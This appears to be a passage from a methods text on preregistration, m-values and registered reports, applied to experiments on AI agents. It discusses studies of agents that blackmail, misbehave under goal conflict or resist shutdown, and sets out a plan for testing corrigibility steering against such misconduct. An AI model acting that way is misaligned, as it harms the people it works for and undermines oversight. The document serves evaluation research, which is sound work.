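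In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents a data set, a question and a short statement of belief, such as that immigration weakens support for welfare, and told them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. On the immigration data from the many-analyst project, agents with opposite beliefs differed by 0.020 in their average estimates, compared with 0.028 for human teams with opposite views. When the researchers scrambled the data to remove any link between immigration and attitudes, the agents still differed by 0.008.

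Most of these reports looked sound. An AI reviewer passed 137 of 160, and for 31 of a sample of 40, most of the human experts who read the report found no major error. The experts did not agree closely, so a pass from any one of them is weak evidence that a report is sound. Miao and colleagues had logged every model, so they could also see where the bias came in. The two groups of agents had almost identical results in the first round, and their results diverged as they decided what to try next. The agents then widened the gap by choosing final models that suited their beliefs. This may be why a stated belief mattered more here than in the study by Bertran and colleagues, where telling agents what to expect had only a modest effect.

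### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number that would expose this kind of selection. The m-value, short for multiverse value, is the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one:

m = P(result of a plausible analysis is at least as extreme as the reported result)

An m-value is the proportion of plausible analyses of the same data that would give a result at least as extreme as the published one. A p-value, by contrast, concerns the results the same analysis would give on new data. Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value with Agentic Bootstrap, in which AI agents carry out and log many plausible analyses. If 6 of 200 logged analyses are at least as extreme as the published one, m is 0.03.

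They applied this to the human analyses in the immigration project. If those analyses had been typical draws from the same set as the agents' analyses, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05 and about 1% a value below 0.01. The actual shares were 13.5% and 1.8%. Selective reporting would produce such an excess, but so would agents using a narrower range of methods than people. Gao and Xiao's agents explored fewer methods, and if the same is true here, some ordinary human analyses will look extreme only because no agent used them.

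A low m-value is therefore a reason to check an analysis more closely, but it can't show that the analysis is wrong. A researcher may get an unusual result because they alone noticed a flaw in the data and corrected for it. A high m-value can also mislead, since a hundred agents that share a faulty parser will agree with one another.

The m-value also depends on which choices the agents vary, so a steering team has to exclude tuned settings from the calculation. In the example where steering works at only six of 110 settings, an m-value over all 1,760 specifications would be around 0.05 or lower for any result from a working setting, which would flag the team for tuning its layer. Among the 16 specifications under which the claim must hold, the reported drop in blackmail is the largest estimate, so its m-value is 1/16, or about 0.06, the lowest possible with 16 specifications.

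## Preregistration and registered reports

An m-value or a specification curve can expose a selective result once a study is finished. Preregistration can make selection harder from the start. A team writes down its hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting any data, then files the plan in a public registry that records the date. It can keep the plan private for a while and file a new version if the plan changes. *Registered report*, a 2023 survey of psychologists' views on preregistration, explains that if the team doesn't file a new version, readers can find the changes by comparing the plan with the finished paper.

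A preregistered plan restricts a team only as far as it is detailed. Wicherts and colleagues, who listed 34 degrees of freedom in psychology, say that an ideal plan describes every step, allows only one reading of each and rules out any other steps. For example, "We will exclude incoherent transcripts" can be read in many ways unless the plan also names the judge model, its prompt and the fluency score below which the team drops a transcript.

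Teams often have good reasons to depart from a plan, such as a provider withdrawing a model or a statistical method not suiting the data. A useful report of a deviation includes what changed, whether the team had already seen the results, and what the original plan would have found. But many papers don't report their deviations. Maziarz (2026), in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, cites a comparison of 300 psychology papers with their plans, which found that the plans often lacked detail and that undisclosed deviations were frequent. Maziarz also cites a study in which about half of the reports of preregistered psychology experiments omitted at least one planned hypothesis. Gringras was unusually open in listing ten departures from the plan for the scaffolding study.

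### Acceptance before the results

A registered report adds peer review to preregistration. The researchers send a journal their introduction, methods and analysis plan before they collect data, so reviewers can still ask for a better control or a larger sample. If the editor approves the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the agreed methods. Later changes must be minor and approved by the editor, though the researchers can add exploratory analyses to the final paper. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025).

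After an ordinary preregistration, the journal can still reject a null result, and the researchers can still leave it unpublished. A registered report stops the journal from favouring positive results and removes much of the researchers' incentive to produce them.

### Comparisons with ordinary studies

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, checked whether each paper's first hypothesis was supported, in both registered reports and a random sample of ordinary psychology papers. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, recorded the main effect in every preregistered study they could find and in randomly chosen older papers. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, excluded registered reports and matched each preregistered study with an ordinary one from the same year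 that cited similar work. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* counted how many studies linking brain measures to psychological traits had at least one significant result.

| Comparison | Preregistered | Not preregistered | Positive results | Effect size (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | 71, all registered reports | 152 | 44% v 96% | – |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 93, including 16 registered reports | 900 | 64% v 79% | median 0.16 v 0.36 |
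| Van den Akker and colleagues | 193, no registered reports | 193 | 69% v 68% | mean 0.29 v 0.36 |
| *Brain Association Studies in 2024* | 26 | 489 | 81% v 97% | – |

The study with the closest matching, by Van den Akker and colleagues, found the smallest difference between preregistered and other studies, and it was not significant for either positive results or effect sizes. Vaccaro mistakenly cites this study as evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. The preregistered studies did more often include a calculation of the sample size needed (55% against 23%), and they had larger samples, with a median of 216 people against 116.

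However, their result doesn't show that preregistration has no effect on positive results. Their 99% interval for the odds is wide enough that, if 68% of results are positive without preregistration, the interval runs from about 55% to 79% with it. They also had to count results differently in the two groups. For preregistered studies, they counted only results that matched a planned hypothesis, while for the others they counted nearly every test in the results section.

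They also departed from their own plan. They left out hypotheses that predicted no effect, because they realised that their count for ordinary studies assumed every hypothesis predicted an effect. They disclosed the change and also ran the planned analysis, which gave almost the same answer.

### Why the cause remains unclear

The gap between 44% and 96% is too large to be chance. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, the studies would need 96% power to get that many positive results, and psychology studies rarely have that much. But the gap could come entirely from what journals publish. Suppose researchers run 100 studies without p-hacking, and 44 support the hypothesis. If journals publish all 44 but only two of the 56 negative ones, about 96% of the published studies will be positive. Scheel and colleagues say a plausible explanation is that registered reports have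 less publication bias, fewer false positives or both.

The two groups of studies may also have tested different kinds of hypothesis. Of the preregistered studies that Schäfer and Schwarz found, 55% were replications, which researchers may run because they doubt the original result. A larger share of the preregistered studies also compared separate groups of people, a design that tends to give smaller effects than testing the same people twice. By a rough calculation, giving both groups of studies the same mix of designs would remove about a quarter of the gap in effect size. Most of the remaining gap comes from studies that compared separate groups of people, where the median effect was 0.12 with preregistration and 0.34 without. In studies that tested the same people twice, the medians were 0.31 with preregistration and 0.38 without.

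Researchers also decide for themselves whether to preregister. Those who do may be more careful in other ways, or may expect a small effect and want to make sure they can publish it. Matching studies by topic doesn't remove these differences. A journal or funder could remove them by randomly assigning which teams preregister, and could then compare how well the two groups' findings replicate.

*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports higher for rigour and overall quality, and found no difference in novelty or creativity, despite a common worry that registered reports make research dull.

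### A retracted success story

In *High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) reported that 86% of their attempts to replicate 16 new findings succeeded, and they credited rigorous methods, including preregistration. The 17 authors included the head of the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration. *Registered report* cited the finding as evidence that preregistration can greatly increase replication rates.

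The journal retracted the paper in 2024. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024) had pointed out that the project's registered plan addressed a different question, whether merely studying an effect makes it shrink. The project found no such decline, and the paper put most of those results in a supplement. The measures and analyses behind the paper's main claim were not preregistered, although the paper said they were. The retraction notice also cites the choice of outcome measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data".

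The study could not have shown that preregistration works even if the plan had matched the paper, because it had no comparison group of findings produced without these methods. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica (2024), a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, writes that the paper was inconsistent about which findings counted as original discoveries. She found registered plans for only a handful of the pilot studies.

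Critics could show what had happened by comparing the public plan with the paper. But a plan is useful only if someone reads it, and by then the paper had already passed peer review. The investigation took more than seven months. Gelman, commenting on Jessica's post, says that preregistration, like other methodological tools, can improve good science but can't rescue bad science. He thinks it mostly makes strong-looking results harder to get from a weak study, which gives researchers less reason to run one.

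### Honest plans and fragile results

Maziarz argues that even perfect preregistration would not end the replication crisis. Journals reward results that differ from earlier ones, and small changes in design can alter many results, so researchers have a reason to register designs they expect to give a new answer. For example, a drug company can enrol only the patients most likely to benefit and follow its plan exactly. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking". It doesn't require bad intent. If 20 teams each register one honest test of an effect that doesn't exist, about one will get a false positive, and other researchers may notice only that result.

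This argument applies strongly to agent tests, because a researcher who has read the blackmail studies knows roughly which details make a model misbehave and could register a scenario that is almost certain to produce misbehaviour. Preregistration can't fix this unless the plan covers many scenarios.

Preregistration can still help, even if it doesn't solve the whole crisis. Maziarz himself cites a study of 15,992 test statistics from economics experiments, which concluded that detailed analysis plans can meaningfully reduce p-hacking. He also suggests running multiverse analyses, which a team can preregister.

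### Vaccaro's template for AI experiments

Standard preregistration forms for psychology don't cover model versions or retry limits, so Vaccaro proposes a template for experiments with AI agents. The table lists the template's main parts.

| Part of the plan | What the team records |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version or checkpoint, sampling settings, date of access, and limits on tokens, time and retries |
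| Prompts | The full wording of every instruction and example, and the source of any documents the model can look up |
| Judge | Exact version, full prompt, and what to do if judges disagree or refuse to answer |
| Exclusions | How to treat malformed, refused or filtered responses |
| Pilot history | How many prompts and which models the team has tried, and whether the results shaped its hypotheses |
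| Analysis | Main outcome, statistical test, decision rule, and which analyses are exploratory |
| Robustness checks | Every model, prompt and setting to vary, and how to combine the results |

The pilot history is the most important addition. A team that tried 15 prompts before settling on one has done nothing wrong, but readers should trust its result less than if it had kept its first prompt. The team also has to confirm that it hasn't started collecting data for the main study.

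The template allows a design to change in stages if the team writes the rules beforehand. In Vaccaro's example, if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, the team adds 500 tokens of context, and if it is above 90%, the team switches to a reserve set of harder questions. The team therefore decides how to respond to each result before anyone knows which change would favour the hypothesis.

Vaccaro designed the template for behavioural experiments, so it has no entries for the layer, the multiplier, the contrast or the control vectors. A steering team would have to add them.

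### Preregistration in the propensity study

Järviniemi and colleagues preregistered their study of what makes agents misbehave across 11 scenarios. The plan set out three questions: how much strategic factors matter, whether they matter more in capable models, and which individual factors have grown in influence. It also specified the form of the regression, its prior and a minimum list of models. Järviniemi and colleagues answer these questions first and report further analyses separately, including the finding that agents hardly responded to whether misconduct would succeed.

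They list three deviations. They dropped three models that proved very expensive, fitted one regression instead of the planned two, and changed the baseline for measuring how well the factors predicted misconduct. The original baseline would have moved the share attributed to strategic factors away from 50%, but only slightly in most cases. Using one regression made almost no difference to the estimates.

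The plan left some choices open. It didn't say how to calculate the baseline when combining several models or scenarios, and the researchers revised the factors during the project. Late in the work, they also realised they should have adjusted for the number of values each factor could take. They didn't have time to refit everything, so they reported the omission and estimated that its effect would be small.

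Preregistration did not prevent the study's most misleading result. The trend towards greater sensitivity to goal conflict concerned a registered question, but it came largely from one scenario about buying computer chips. The researchers discovered this when they investigated the unusually large effects for the Claude 4.5 models. In the SteerCheck study, however, the plan constrained the conclusion, because Luo and colleagues had committed to a strict test and reported that their vector failed it.

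### Is a one-dollar experiment worth registering?

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) offer a different remedy in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. They released software that lets anyone easily repeat their experiments and swap in another model. Vaccaro quotes their doubt about preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds.

A registered plan records what a team intended, which matters most when the study is hard to repeat. If repeating it takes 30 seconds, readers can ignore the team's intentions and look at new results. They can also change the prompt, the model and the question to learn how far the finding extends, which a registered plan can't show. Time spent on plans might be better spent on making experiments easier to rerun.

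Vaccaro replies that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are easy to repeat, because researchers can then easily search for a setting that works. She compares these experiments to reviews of published studies, which researchers now commonly register even though they are also easy to redo. The comparison shows that researchers can accept registration for studies that are easy to repeat, but it doesn't show that registration improved the reviews.

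Horton and colleagues are right that a rerun will quickly expose a lucky result, whether or not the team filed a plan. But it won't reveal that the scenario was carefully chosen, and few outsiders will try other scenarios. Many studies also cost far more than a dollar. Palisade's shutdown study took more than 100,000 trials, and human labels are expensive. Nobody can rerun a commercial model at all after its provider withdraws it.

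For a simple experiment on an open model, running and publishing every defensible specification is probably better than registering one. A team can also do both by registering the whole set of specifications and a rule for combining them, as Vaccaro suggests, so that it can't choose a flattering set afterwards. Registration is most valuable when a study is expensive or hard to repeat, or when the team has a strong stake in the result.

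A more serious objection to preregistration is that a team can run its study before registering it. A psychologist who does this still needs new participants, and a lucky result will probably not appear again with them. An AI team can run its entire study in an afternoon, find the scenario in which steering works best, register a plan for that scenario and run it again. The second run will confirm the first. Readers will then trust the result more than they would have without the plan, because the time stamp is genuine and the team followed the plan.

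Vaccaro's answer is to require the team to disclose its pilot history. A dishonest team can still lie, but lying is riskier once it has signed a statement and published its raw outputs and code. Disclosure should help with the many researchers who would search for a favourable result without thinking of it as cheating. It does little against deliberate deception, because unpublished runs leave no public trace. A stronger safeguard is to test on something the team could not have tried, such as scenarios that others keep secret until the team has filed its plan.

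Vaccaro also considers the worry that strict plans would discourage unexpected discoveries. Preregistration still allows exploration, and a surprising result becomes more convincing if the team labels it exploratory and then confirms it in a registered study.

### A plan for the imagined study

The team that wants to make an email agent safer could file a plan like this one. They would still tune on the original grid of 110 layer and multiplier combinations, but would test the chosen setting on many more scenarios.

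| Part of the plan | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | Steering towards corrigibility reduces misconduct more than a random push of the same strength |
| Model and vector | One exact checkpoint; 300 question pairs; activations read at the answer letter |
| Tuning data | Four scenarios that the test will not use, with 10 runs of each at every setting |
| Selection rule | The lowest misconduct rate among settings that keep at least 95% of emails coherent, lower accuracy on an ability test by at most 3 points, and leave the agent able to answer factual questions about its inbox; the smaller multiplier wins a tie |
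| Test scenarios | 20 new ones, five for each kind of misconduct, with 50 runs per condition |
| Conditions | No steering; the corrigibility vector; 50 random vectors, each used once per scenario; a vector for general caution; a prompt that asks the agent to accept correction |
| Primary metric | The share of harmful transcripts with random vectors minus the share with the corrigibility vector, averaged equally over the 20 scenarios |
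| Judge | One exact version with a fixed prompt; people also label 200 transcripts from each of the two main conditions without knowing which is which |

Tuning takes 4,400 runs and the test takes 5,000, compared with 44,000 steered runs for the original design. With only 40 runs per setting, the team may not find the best layer, but a poor choice can't inflate the result because the test uses new scenarios. If no setting passes the selection rule, the team reports that steering failed.

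If the true effect varies by about 10 points between scenarios, the standard error is about 3 points, and a 95% interval extends 6 or 7 points on either side of the estimate. The team decides in advance that a drop of less than 10 points is too small to be useful. An interval that lies entirely below 10 counts against the claim, even if it excludes zero. An interval that excludes zero and reaches 10 supports the claim, and any other result is inconclusive. If steering has no effect, this design has roughly an 85% chance of giving a result that counts against the claim.

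The team applies the same rule to the difference between the corrigibility and caution vectors. If the interval for that difference lies entirely below 10, the team can still say that steering reduces misconduct, but it can't attribute the reduction to corrigibility. It also promises to report in the abstract any kind of misconduct that rises by more than 10 points, so that readers learn of a dangerous failure even when the average result is good. The results from severity scores, a second judge and the comparison with a prompt are secondary, and the team reports them regardless of outcome.

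One staged rule covers scenarios in which the agent rarely misbehaves. Before any steered tests, the team runs each scenario 20 times without steering and replaces any that produces fewer than two harmful transcripts with the next scenario on a fixed-order reserve list. It then discards these screening runs, because reusing them would inflate the unsteered misconduct rate. Screening may still favour scenarios whose exact details happen to trigger misconduct in the unsteered agent, in which case almost any steering would reduce it. The primary metric therefore compares the corrigibility vector with random vectors instead of with no steering.

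The plan also records the pilot history, for example that the team tried 30 drafts of the tuning scenarios on two models. Other researchers write the test scenarios and the reserve list without seeing the tuning results. At first they give the team only a cryptographic hash, a short code that would change if anyone edited the texts. The team files the hash with the plan and receives the scenarios once it has chosen its layer and multiplier.
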